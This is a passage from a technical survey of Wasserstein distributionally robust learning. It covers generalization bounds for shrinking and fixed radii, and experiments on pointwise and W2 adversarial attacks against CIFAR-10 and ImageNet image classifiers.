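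A second experiment tested whether the gap between training and test accuracy grows with network size, as predicted. Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images against one-step attacks in the $\ell_1$, Euclidean and maximum norms, with ten runs for each budget. The gap did not increase sharply with width or depth. This suggests that bounds proportional to width are pessimistic for trained networks, but it does not contradict them, because they cover every network in a class and training selects only one.

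The results on input dimension are harder to interpret. Networks with 196 input pixels had a larger gap than networks with 3,136, whereas Yin and colleagues had found that the adversarial gap increases with dimension. Chu considers the new result consistent with dimension having an effect only through $n^{-1/d}$. But for 1,000 images, that factor rises from 0.965 at 196 pixels to 0.998 at 3,136, while the measured gap falls.

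### Linear regression between the two adversaries

For the squared loss, a $W_1$ adversary can make the risk infinite, so the useful range of orders is $2\le p\le\infty$. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, found a formula that covers the whole range when labels are fixed and inputs are unbounded:

$$R_\rho(P_n,f)=\max_{t}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge0,\;\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\rho^p.$$

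Each $t_i$ is a separate pointwise budget for one example, and the distributional adversary decides how to divide the total. At $p=\infty$ every example gets $\rho$, as in ordinary adversarial training. At $p=2$ the best division is proportional to the existing errors, and the worst-case risk is the square of

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\rho\|w\|_*.$$

With the maximum norm on inputs, minimising this expression is the square-root Lasso, an established method for regression with few relevant inputs.

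For two examples with errors 1 and 3, $\|w\|_*=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the ordinary risk is 5. The pointwise adversary raises both errors by 0.5, for a risk of 7.25. The $W_2$ adversary raises them by about 0.22 and 0.67, for a risk of 7.49. The two adversarial risks are close here because both examples already have nonzero errors, so neither adversary uses budget where it has little effect.

As with the hinge loss, $w=0$ is optimal for large enough radii, but here the threshold depends on $p$. It is the norm of the average of $y_i x_i$, divided by the root mean square of the labels for $p=2$ and by their mean absolute value for $p=\infty$. The root mean square is at least as large as the mean absolute value, so $w=0$ becomes optimal for the $W_2$ learner at the same radius or a smaller one.

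Stefansson and colleagues also study how well the method recovers a true linear model with Gaussian noise. They measure error by the average squared difference between the learned and true predictions at the training inputs. With a radius of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, this error is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability. The bound improves to order $1/n$ for attacks in the maximum norm if few true weights are nonzero and the inputs satisfy a condition that limits their correlation. These rates are the same for every $p$ from 2 to $\infty$, and the learner can set the radius without knowing the noise level.

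Simulations with $p=2$, 3, 6 and $\infty$ matched both rates. The faster rate appeared with ten independently drawn inputs, five of them relevant, and the slower rate with two correlated inputs. These guarantees do not bound the difference between the worst-case risks under $P$ and $P_n$, so they are not directly comparable to the covering-number bounds. The guarantees also require the radius to shrink as the sample grows. Because they are upper bounds, Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the choice of $p$ makes a significant difference in some problems.

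## Bounds for radii that shrink with the sample, 2020 to 2026

A radius that shrinks as the sample grows can account only for sampling error, not for a fixed shift in the data. To see how small it can be, consider the linear loss $f(z)=z$ on the real line. An adversary with radius $\rho$ raises the average loss by exactly $\rho$, so $R(P,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)$ holds whenever the sample mean falls short of the true mean by at most $\rho$. That shortfall is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a radius of this order is necessary, and for this loss it is also enough. A ball that contains $P$ needs a larger radius, of order $n^{-1/d}$. Since 2020, several papers have extended the $1/\sqrt n$ result to whole classes of losses.

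### Sampling error and the variation of the loss

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap of a single hypothesis by the range of its loss. Gao instead bounds it by the variation of the loss, meaning how much the loss changes when an example moves. For $p=1$ the variation is the Lipschitz constant, and for $p=2$ it is the root mean square of the gradient. The argument needs $P$ to satisfy a transportation-information inequality with some constant $\tau$:

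$$W_p(Q,P)^2\le\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\quad\text{for every } Q,$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A small reweighting of $P$ must then also be a small move in transport distance.

For $p=1$, this inequality holds for every $P$ with tails at least as light as those of a Gaussian, and for bounded data $\tau=2\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^2$ suffices. The condition for $p=2$ is much stricter. Suppose $P$ puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and $Q$ moves a further share $\eta$ from 0 to 1. The divergence is about $2\eta^2$, while $W_1^2=\eta^2$ and $W_2^2=\eta$. The inequality for $W_1$ holds with $\tau=1/2$, but no constant works for $W_2$ for all small $\eta$. The $W_2$ inequality fails in the same way for any distribution that consists of separated clusters.

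For $p=1$ and an $L$-Lipschitz loss, an argument that goes back to Marton gives the bound in a few steps. Let $A$ be the event that $R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)$ exceeds $s$, and consider the distribution of the whole sample given $A$. Its divergence from the original distribution of the sample is $\log(1/\Pr(A))$. The transport inequality carries over to $n$ independent examples with constant $n\tau$, if the distance between two samples is the sum of the distances between their examples. An optimal plan therefore turns the original distribution into the conditional one with a total movement of at most $\sqrt{n\tau\log(1/\Pr(A))}$ on average. The average gap is 0 before the move and at least $s$ afterwards, but a total movement of $D$ changes the gap by at most $LD/n$. Hence $s\le L\sqrt{\tau\log(1/\Pr(A))/n}$. In other words, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

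$$R(P,f)\le R(P_n,f)+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}.$$

Gao's Theorem 1 replaces the conditioning with an exponential reweighting and so covers losses that are not Lipschitz. For $1\le p\le2$, it gives

$$R(P_n,f)\ge\inf\Big\{R(Q,f):\,W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau t/n}\Big\}.$$

In high dimensions the sample lies far from $P$, but for any one loss it behaves as if it were within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the gradient changes by at most $H$ times the distance moved, the version for $p=2$ gives a gap of at most

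$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla f\|^2\big)^{1/2}+\frac{H\tau t}{n}.$$

The root-mean-square gradient of a loss can be much smaller than its Lipschitz constant. For example, a loss with slope 1 on 1% of the probability mass and slope near 0 elsewhere has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a root-mean-square gradient of about 0.1.

### From one loss to a class

A cover of the parameter set $\Theta$ at the single scale $1/n$ extends the bound to a class. For $p=1$ and losses that reach their steepest slope at infinity, $R(P,f)\le R_{\rho_n}(P_n,f)$ then holds for all hypotheses at once, up to a remainder of order $1/n$, with

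$$\rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,\big(t+\log N(\Theta,1/n)\big)}{n}}.$$

For $k$ parameters in a unit ball, $\log N(\Theta,1/n)$ is at most $k\log(1+2n)$, so the radius is of order $\sqrt{k\log n/n}$. For example, with ten parameters and data uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube, $\tau=20$ suffices. With a million examples and $t=3$, the radius is about 0.054, whereas a ball must have a radius above 0.14 to contain $P$. With 100 million examples, the radius is 0.006, and a ball must have a radius above 0.09 to contain $P$.

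This radius always grows with the number of parameters, even for classes whose Rademacher complexity does not. Gao therefore also gives a local argument, which measures complexity separately for flat and steep hypotheses. Let $\psi(r)$ bound the Rademacher complexity of the set of hypotheses and their scaled-down copies that have Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt r$. For linear predictors $w\cdot x$, $\psi(r)=\sqrt{r\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/n}$ is such a bound, and its fixed point, where $\psi(r^*)=r^*$, is $r^*=\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/n$.

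If $\psi$ grows no faster than $\sqrt r$, then $\psi(r)\le\sqrt{r\,r^*}$ for every $r\ge r^*$. Hypotheses with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore add at most about $L\sqrt{r^*}$ to the gap, which is also what a $W_1$ adversary with radius $\sqrt{r^*}$ adds to their risk. A slightly larger radius thus covers the complexity of each hypothesis in proportion to its own slope. Only the flattest hypotheses, with $L^2<r^*$, leave a remainder. The resulting Corollary 4 is

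$$R(P,f)\le R_{\rho_n}(P_n,f)+4r^*+\frac2n,\qquad \rho_n=2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}+\sqrt{4r^*+\frac2n},$$

for all $f$ in $F$, with a failure probability of at most $e^{-t}$ times a factor of order $\log n$. When $r^*$ is of order $1/n$, the radius is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the remainder of order $1/n$.

For linear classifiers with hinge loss, weights of norm at most 1 and inputs in the unit ball, a variant of this result gives a radius of about 0.18 and a remainder of 0.0006 at $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence. Neither number depends on the input dimension $d$. For many distributions, however, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ varies with $d$. If the inputs are $d$ independent standard normal variables, for example, it equals $d$, and the radius is again of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. For a network with $h$ hidden units, smooth activations and orthonormal first-layer weights, Gao obtains a radius of order $\sqrt{h/n}$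 with $p=2$.

The condition on the steepest slope can fail when losses rise at different rates in different directions. In Gao's newsvendor example, a retailer orders stock before knowing the demand and bears one cost per unsold unit and another per unit short. A $W_1$ adversary may then achieve only a fraction of the Lipschitz bound. Gao compensates by multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger cost to the smaller, so costs of 1 and 4 quadruple the radius.

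All of these guarantees concern the risk under $P$ alone. They show that robust training with a small radius has excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as ordinary training, but not that it does better.

### Fixed radii close to zero

In *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (2021), An and Gao apply the same idea to a fixed adversary with a small budget. They also extend Gao's shrinking radius to losses with kinks and to examples drawn from a Markov chain instead of independently.

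For a fixed radius they compare $R_\rho(P,f)$ with $R_\rho(P_n,f)$, as Lee and Raginsky did, but without using multipliers. Their starting point is an expansion for small radii. With $p=2$ and a smooth loss,

$$R_\rho(P,f)=R(P,f)+\rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla f\|^2\big)^{1/2}+O(\rho^2),$$

and the same holds around the sample. Subtracting one from the other leaves the ordinary gap, $\rho$ times the gap between two gradient norms, and a remainder of order $\rho^2$. Their Theorem 4 makes this uniform over the class. For $p=2$ and sufficiently small radii, it gives with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$, for every $f$ in $F$,

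$$|R_\rho(P_n,f)-R_\rho(P,f)|\le2\mathfrak R_n(F)+M\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}+\frac{\rho}{2\eta}\Big(2\mathfrak R_n(G)+L^2\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}\Big)+O(\rho^2).$$

Here $G$ is the class of squared gradient norms $\|\nabla f\|^2$, and $\eta$ is a positive lower bound on the root-mean-square gradient of every loss, under both $P$ and $P_n$. The losses must lie between 0 and $M$ and share a Lipschitz constant $L$. They may have kinks, but between kinks the gradient must vary smoothly, and little data may lie near the kinks. (If the gradient is only Hölder continuous between kinks, the power of $\rho$ in the remainder is lower.)

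At $\rho=0$ only the ordinary bound remains, while the multiplier term in Lee and Raginsky's bound becomes infinite. A quadratic loss shows why the multiplier says so little about the gap here. Let $f(z)=z^2/2$ on the real line, which is not Lipschitz but has a simple formula for $p=2$. If $s$ is the root mean square of $z$ under $P$, and $s_n$ the same for the sample, the worst-case risks are $(s+\rho)^2/2$ and $(s_n+\rho)^2/2$. The gap is therefore

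$$R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P_n,f)=\frac{s^2-s_n^2}{2}+\rho\,(s-s_n).$$

With $s=1$ and $s_n=0.9$, the gap falls from 0.105 at $\rho=0.1$ to 0.095 at $\rho=0$. Over the same range, the optimal multiplier under $P$, $\tfrac12+s/(2\rho)$, rises from 5.5 to infinity. Lee and Raginsky's bound grows with this multiplier, even though the gap shrinks.

In this example the terms $\rho^2/2$ cancel. An and Gao bound the second-order terms around $P$ and around $P_n$ separately, so their theorem has a remainder of order $\rho^2$ however large the sample is. At $\rho=0.1$ this remainder is of order 0.01, which matches $1/\sqrt n$ at 10,000 examples. Beyond roughly that point, more data barely improve the bound. Their result is therefore most useful for radii below about $n^{-1/4}$, and Lee and Raginsky's for larger radii.

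For $p=1$, An and Gao's bound also contains $\rho$ times a measure of how far the slopes available to the adversary fall below the Lipschitz constant. This term vanishes for linear classifiers with hinge loss and unbounded inputs, because the adversary can reach the steepest slope from any example.

### Covering all large multipliers at once

In 2026, Birrell and Shen removed both defects in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. They keep Lee and Raginsky's product cover but treat large multipliers differently. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss and $p=2$, a move of length $t$ gains at most $Lt-\lambda t^2$, which never exceeds $L^2/(4\lambda)$. Hence

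$$f(z)\le\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)\le f(z)+\frac{L^2}{4\lambda}.$$

When $\lambda\ge L^2/(4u)$, the penalised loss is within $u$ of $f$, so $f$ alone covers all these multipliers at scale $u$. Only the interval from 0 to $L^2/(4u)$ needs a grid. This interval grows as $u$ shrinks but does not depend on $\rho$. The grid has on the order of $1/u^2$ points, which adds only a logarithmic term inside Dudley's integral.

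The excess-risk bound is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ at every radius if the entropy integral is finite. With $L=M=\mathrm{diam}(Z)=1$ and $p=2$, the multipliers add about $61/\sqrt n$. At $\rho=0.01$ this is about the same as the corresponding term in Lee and Raginsky's bound with Dudley's integral stopped at $M$, but the new term does not grow as $\rho$ goes to 0. Birrell and Shen assume bounded losses that are Lipschitz in the input, bounded transport costs for the allowed moves, and fixed labels.

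Their theorem also applies to transport costs that are zero up to some distance $\delta$ and positive beyond it, so the adversary can move every input by up to $\delta$ without penalty. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalised loss approaches the pointwise worst-case loss over moves of up to $\delta$, which replaces $f$ in the cover. If the cost is infinite beyond $\delta$, the adversary is purely pointwise and the multipliers do not increase the covering number.

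In a second set of results, the adversary can reweight examples before moving them. An optimal-transport-regularised divergence adds an $f$-divergence, such as Kullback-Leibler, for the reweighting to a transport cost for the moves, and the adversary must keep the sum below a set limit. Under smoothness conditions on the costs, Birrell and Shen obtain a rate of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which they describe as the first statistical guarantee for this kind of training. Their result applies only to classification with finitely many labels.

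Rare labels make the constants large, because the adversary can put most of the weight on one class and the sample must contain enough examples of it. In the Kullback-Leibler case, one deviation term contains the factor $e^{m}/p_0$, where $m$ is the largest transport cost and $p_0$ is any number below the probability of the rarest label. If $m=1$, the rarest label has probability 0.01 and $p_0=0.005$, this factor is about 544. For losses between 0 and 1, the sample must then contain about 44 million examples for the theorem to rule out a deviation of 0.1 beyond the complexity term with 95% confidence.

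### Upper bounds with no added error

The bounds so far leave an error term, if only of order $1/n$. Gao could remove it for linear predictors by requiring $\|w\|\ge c>0$, since enlarging the radius by the remainder divided by $c$ then covers it. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick did the same for general smooth losses in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, and Le and Malick did it for continuous losses in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*. Both papers prove that, with high probability,

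$$R(P,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)\quad\text{for all } f\in F.$$

The key is a lower bound on the multiplier, whereas Lee and Raginsky needed an upper bound. Suppose that for every $f$ the multiplier that is optimal around the sample is at least $\lambda_{\text{low}}>0$. Suppose also that, for all multipliers from $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ upwards, the average penalised loss on the sample falls short of its expectation by at most $a/\sqrt n$. Since $\lambda/\lambda_{\text{low}}\ge1$, this error is at most $\lambda$ times $a/(\lambda_{\text{low}}\sqrt n)$, and so

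$$\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\lambda,f}\;\ge\;\lambda\Big(\rho^p-\frac{a}{\lambda_{\text{low}}\sqrt n}\Big)+\mathbb{E}_P\,\varphi_{\lambda,f}.$$

By duality, the right-hand side is at least the worst-case risk around $P$ for the reduced transport budget in brackets. The sampling error reduces the budget instead of adding a term to the bound. As long as the reduced budget is positive, the worst-case risk around the sample is an upper bound on the true risk.

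Dudley's integral enters through $a$, because the error bound has to hold for the whole class at once. Le and Malick require a transport budget $\rho^p$ greater than $\alpha/\sqrt n$, where

$$\alpha=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\Big)\Big(C(F)+\frac2{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta}.$$

The integral uses packing numbers, which give the largest number of functions in the class that are all at least $u$ apart and differ little from covering numbers. A richer class therefore needs a larger minimum radius.

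The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is for the transport budget. For $p=1$ the budget is the radius, but for squared distance it is the square of the radius, so the radius is of order $n^{-1/4}$. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, the radius is 0.001 for $p=1$ and about 0.032 for squared distance.

Azizian and colleagues obtain a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ for squared distance under additional assumptions. Their data space is convex and compact, $P$ stays away from its boundary, and the losses are twice differentiable with root-mean-square gradients bounded away from zero. For such losses, the optimal multiplier grows like $1/\rho$ at small radii. Offsetting the same sampling error therefore requires a budget of only $\rho\rho_n$, for some $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, and $\rho^2$ exceeds this amount when $\rho>\rho_n$.

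Le and Malick assume a compact data space, a continuous transport cost, continuous losses, a loss class that is compact in the sup norm, and a finite entropy integral. They need neither derivatives nor convexity. Their conditions cover the hinge loss, $k$-means clustering, ReLU networks and costs that allow label changes, but exclude losses with jumps, such as a classifier's error count.

### The critical radius and samples that are too small

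The optimal multiplier falls to zero once the adversary can move all the mass to points where the loss is largest. The smallest radius at which this can happen for some hypothesis in the class is the critical radius

$$\rho_{\text{crit}}=\inf_{f\in F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\min_{z'\in\arg\max f}d(z,z')^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For the classifier with margins 0.5, 1.2 and 3 and inputs between $-3$ and 3, the hinge loss is largest at $-3$. The three examples are 3.5, 4.2 and 6 away from that point, so for $p=1$ the critical radius of this single hypothesis is about 4.57. At larger radii its worst-case risk is 4, the maximum loss, regardless of the data or the radius.

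Compactness ensures that a single positive lower bound on the multiplier holds for the whole class. To get this bound, Azizian and colleagues also need to assume that points at a given distance from the maximisers have losses below the maximum by at least a fixed amount, which is the same for all hypotheses, and that the loss falls off at least quadratically near the maximisers. Without this assumption, their guarantee holds only for radii below some unspecified positive constant. Le and Malick show that the assumption strongly restricts the maximisers, and they avoid it by using nonsmooth analysis.

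Both papers require a positive critical radius or a condition that implies one. This excludes any class that contains a constant loss, such as linear classifiers with $w=0$ allowed, because every point maximises a constant loss and the critical radius is then zero. The restriction comes from the proof and is not always necessary. When inputs are bounded and $w$ is small enough, the hinge loss equals $1-y\,w\cdot x$ everywhere. Its sampling gap and the adversary's contribution are then both proportional to the size of $w$, so a $W_1$ radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ still works if the input domain leaves the adversary room to move the examples.

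The theorem of Le and Malick applies only when

$$n>\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_{\text{crit}}^{2p}},$$

where $\beta$ is another constant that grows with $C(F)$ and $1/\lambda_{\text{low}}$. This keeps the minimum budget below a quarter of the critical one. With fewer examples, the theorem gives no guarantee at any radius. Choosing a very large radius instead doesn't help, because the worst-case risk of some hypothesis then equals its maximum loss, which is a true upper bound but a useless one.

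The required sample can be very large. With $M=1$, $\lambda_{\text{low}}=1$, $\delta=0.05$, $p=2$, a critical radius of 0.5 and $C(F)=4.7$ (the estimate for ten parameters with $D=1$), $\alpha$ is about 650 and $\beta$ about 470, so the theorem requires about 320 million examples. At that sample size, the minimum radius is still 0.19.

Le and Malick also bound the robust objective from above. For budgets $\rho^p$ up to $\rho_{\text{crit}}^p/4-\alpha/\sqrt n$, the worst-case risk around the sample is at most the worst-case risk around $P$ with the budget raised by $\alpha/\sqrt n$. For $L$-Lipschitz losses, the worst-case risk around the sample exceeds the true risk by at most $L(\rho^p+\alpha/\sqrt n)^{1/p}$.

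### Coverage of shifted distributions

An upper bound on the risk under $P$ is not yet a guarantee for shifted data. Azizian and colleagues provide one as well. For radii between order $1/\sqrt n$ and roughly half the critical radius, they prove that

$$R(Q,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)\quad\text{whenever } W_2(P,Q)^2\le\rho\,(\rho-\rho_n).$$

If $\rho_n=0.02$, training with $\rho=0.1$ covers every distribution within about 0.089 of $P$. To cover a drift of 0.02, the learner needs a radius of about 0.032. The radius can stay fixed as the sample grows, in which case the distance covered approaches the radius.

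The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the class.

| Guarantee | Radius | Error added to the bound | Distributions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Order $1/\sqrt n$ | Order $1/n$ | $P$ alone |
| An and Gao, shrinking radius | Order $1/\sqrt n$ | Of higher order than the radius | $P$ alone |
| An and Gao, fixed radius, $p=2$ | Small | Order $1/\sqrt n$ plus order $\rho^2$ | All within $\rho$ of $P$ |
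| Birrell and Shen | Any | Order $1/\sqrt n$ | All within the budget around $P$ |
| Azizian and colleagues, $p=2$ | From order $1/\sqrt n$ to about $\rho_{\text{crit}}/2$ | None | All within $\sqrt{\rho(\rho-\rho_n)}$ of $P$ |
| Le and Malick | At least order $n^{-1/(2p)}$ | None | $P$ alone |

These results bound a risk or a worst-case risk. A learner who expects one particular target distribution $Q$ may care more about the excess risk under $Q$, compared with the best hypothesis for $Q$. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound this quantity for $W_1$ training. They assume a bounded data space, losses between 0 and $M$ and a common Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $f_P$ be the best hypothesis under $P$. Up to a statistical error of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the entropy integral is finite, the excess risk under $Q$ is at most

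$$L\max\{0,\,W_1(P,Q)-\rho\}+\big[R_\rho(P,f_P)-R(P,f_P)\big]+\Big[\min_{f\in F}R(P,f)-\min_{f\in F}R(Q,f)\Big].$$

The first term is $L$ times the distance from $Q$ to the ball around $P$, and it vanishes once the ball contains $Q$. The second is the amount that robustness adds to the bound, and it grows with the radius. The third does not depend on the learning method. For ordinary training, the first two terms become $L\,W_1(P,Q)$.

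Robust training improves this bound only if $f_P$ is flatter than the steepest hypotheses in the class. If an adversary can raise the risk of $f_P$ by the full $L\rho$, any radius up to $W_1(P,Q)$ gives the same total as ordinary training. Suppose instead that $L=10$, $f_P$ has Lipschitz constant 2, and $W_1(P,Q)=0.1$. The first two terms then sum to 1 for ordinary training and at most 0.2 for robust training with $\rho=0.1$. Ordinary training would do equally well if it selected $f_P$, so robust training helps by avoiding steeper hypotheses with a similar training loss.

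An example from Li and colleagues shows that distributionally robust training may not improve on ordinary training, even when its radius is large enough to cover the shift in the data. All training data lie at $z=1$, and the loss is $|1-wz|$ with $w$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training selects $w=1$, and so does robust training at every radius below 1. If the data move to $z=1.5$, both have a loss of 0.5, although $w=2/3$ would have none.

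Li and colleagues compare distributionally robust training with robust satisficing, which sets a target for the risk instead of a radius. Robust satisficing chooses the hypothesis with the smallest $k$ such that $R(Q,f)$ exceeds the target by at most $k\,W_1(Q,P_n)$ for every $Q$. In the example, a target of 0.2 leads to $w=0.8$, which reduces the loss at $z=1.5$ to 0.2. If the data move to $z=0.5$ instead, the loss is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for $w=1$. In their theory and in simulations of a newsvendor with two products, distributionally robust training does better when the learner knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the learner knows the direction but substantially underestimates the size.

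## Networks tested under both kinds of perturbation, 2017 to 2026

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally robust deep learning as a generalization of adversarial training*, presented ordinary adversarial training as the $p=\infty$ case of training against a Wasserstein ball. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, pointed out that later papers trained networks against distributional adversaries but still tested them with pointwise attacks. The MNIST experiments of Sinha and colleagues are one example.

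Most of the later experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Under the usual pointwise budget, an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

### Distributional training, pointwise tests

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, turned three pointwise training methods into distributional ones. The simplest trains on images altered by projected gradient ascent. TRADES instead penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its altered copy, and MART increases this penalty on images the network is unsure about.

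Bui's team adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training, whereas Sinha and colleagues kept it fixed. The multiplier rises when the adversary moves images by more than $\varepsilon$ on average and falls when it moves them by less. The transport cost equals the distance up to $\varepsilon$. Beyond that, each further unit of distance adds about 64 times as much to the transport cost, with the recommended setting for CIFAR-10. If the transport cost beyond $\varepsilon$ were infinite, the method would reduce to pointwise training, so its adversary is much closer to a pointwise one than a plain $W_1$ adversary is.

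On CIFAR-10, the distributional versions did slightly better against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four pointwise attacks. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.8% for projected-gradient training, from 49.1% to 49.9% for TRADES, and from 48.2% to 49.1% for MART. These tests used only 1,000 images, so the gain for TRADES was eight images. On a larger network and the full test set, the gains were between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. The fixed-multiplier method of Sinha and colleagues did not reach reasonable accuracy in these experiments.

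The differences were much larger when the attack exceeded the training budget. On MNIST, with a training budget of 0.3 and projected-gradient attacks at 0.375, the three pointwise methods had at most 7% accuracy, while their distributional versions had between 79% and 95%. On CIFAR-10, with the attack budget doubled to 16/255, accuracy was 9.5% for projected-gradient training and 13.0% for its distributional version.

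Both methods were trained with the same nominal budget $\varepsilon$, but by the end of distributional training 78% of the pixel changes exceeded it, none by more than 10%. To test whether this explained the gain, Bui and colleagues repeated pointwise training on CIFAR-10 with larger budgets. Averaged over six attack sizes, accuracy rose by 0.75 points with a budget about 10% larger and fell by 0.07 points with one about 20% larger. Distributional training had raised it by 3.08 points, so a larger budget alone does not account for the improvement.

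These studies did not evaluate a covering-number bound. Their accuracy gains could not confirm one either, because such a bound does not predict which of two training methods gives the more accurate network.

### Spreading the attack budget unevenly

Bai, Jiang and colleagues built an attack that uses the freedom of a $W_2$ budget. For small radii, the worst-case distribution moves each image by a distance proportional to the size of the loss gradient there:

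$$\|x_i'-x_i\|=\rho\;\frac{\|\nabla f(z_i)\|_*}{\Big(\frac1n\sum_j\|\nabla f(z_j)\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2}}.$$

The attack takes 50 small steps. In each step, an image where the loss is twice as steep moves twice as far. After each step, the attack rescales all the displacements together so that their root mean square stays within $\rho$.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Cross-entropy loss keeps rising after the network misclassifies an image, so an attack that maximises it wastes budget on images the network already gets wrong. Bai and colleagues instead used a loss based on the difference between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, and set it to zero once the network makes an error. This lets the attack use its budget on images the network still classifies correctly.

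The tested networks come from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist pointwise attacks. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm.

| Attack | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| $W_2$, cross-entropy loss | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| $W_2$, score-based loss without the cut-off | 79.00% | 78.69% |
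| $W_2$, score-based loss with the cut-off | 45.46% | 61.69% |

This comparison uses equal budgets, $\rho=\varepsilon$, in the same norm. Spreading the budget unevenly lowers the networks' accuracy by a further 12 points in the maximum norm and 14 in the Euclidean norm. The higher accuracies in the middle rows show that those attacks are weak, since an ideal $W_2$ attack would lower accuracy at least as much as the pointwise one. Even the strongest attack in the table may miss some errors, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

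The conference version of *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* tests the strength of its attack. For each of 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, a separate method searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify it. The root mean square of these changes was 0.000711, less than a fifth of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. An attack with this $W_2$ budget could copy those changes and succeed on all 1,000 images, but the paper's attack succeeded on 934.

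In the same version, the size of the drop varies widely between networks. One network has 51.56% accuracy under the pointwise attack but only 29.66% under the $W_2$ attack, while another drops only from 49.25% to 41.85%. The network with the highest pointwise accuracy, 70.69%, falls to 55.17% under the $W_2$ attack, while one with 66.11% pointwise accuracy falls only to 59.34%. Pointwise rankings are therefore an unreliable guide to distributional robustness. Accuracy also dropped on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

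Bai and colleagues also computed bounds, using loss gradients instead of covering numbers. Computing their lower bound on the share of accuracy that survives an attack takes about a second per hundred images, compared with several minutes or more for AutoAttack. The bound is valid only in the limit of small budgets, and at a pointwise budget of 8/255 it was higher than the measured value for some networks.

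Their guarantee for new data relies on the distance between $P$ and $P_n$, which shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. With $n = 50{,}000$ images and $d = 3{,}072$ colour values per image, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.9965. If we ignore constants, the allowance for sampling error is almost the full range of a colour value and over thirty times the attack budget. They mention the entropy integral as a possible way to improve the analysis but do not evaluate it.

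### Training against the uneven attack

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, an overlapping team (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks could learn to resist this attack. They trained five networks from RobustBench for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the training data). All five were WideResNets, a family of large image classifiers, with 28 or 34 layers.

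A $W_2$ attack has to divide its budget across the whole training set, but each training step uses only 512 images. Bai's team estimated the typical gradient size from a tenth of the training images and gave batches with steeper losses a larger share of the budget. They trained the networks with a distributional version of TRADES at a radius of 8/255 and tested them under $W_2$ and pointwise attacks of the same size.

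| Network, by its original authors | Unperturbed accuracy, before → after | Pointwise attack, before → after | $W_2$ attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
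| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the $W_2$ attack rose for every network, by 1 to 10 points. Pointwise accuracy rose only for the two networks whose original training had used no extra data. The other three had also been trained on large additional datasets, and the extra epochs on 40,000 original CIFAR-10 images reduced both their pointwise and unperturbed accuracy.

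The gains are probably somewhat overstated. They come from the best of several training configurations for each network, and they are measured against the original networks, not networks given the same extra epochs of pointwise training. The tests also used only 20 attack steps. Before any extra training, the 2019 network had 53.08% pointwise and 40.05% $W_2$ accuracy under the 2023 study's stronger attacks, about 3 or 4 percentage points less than in the table. Bai and colleagues did not evaluate a generalization bound.

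### Robust overfitting and a combined uncertainty set

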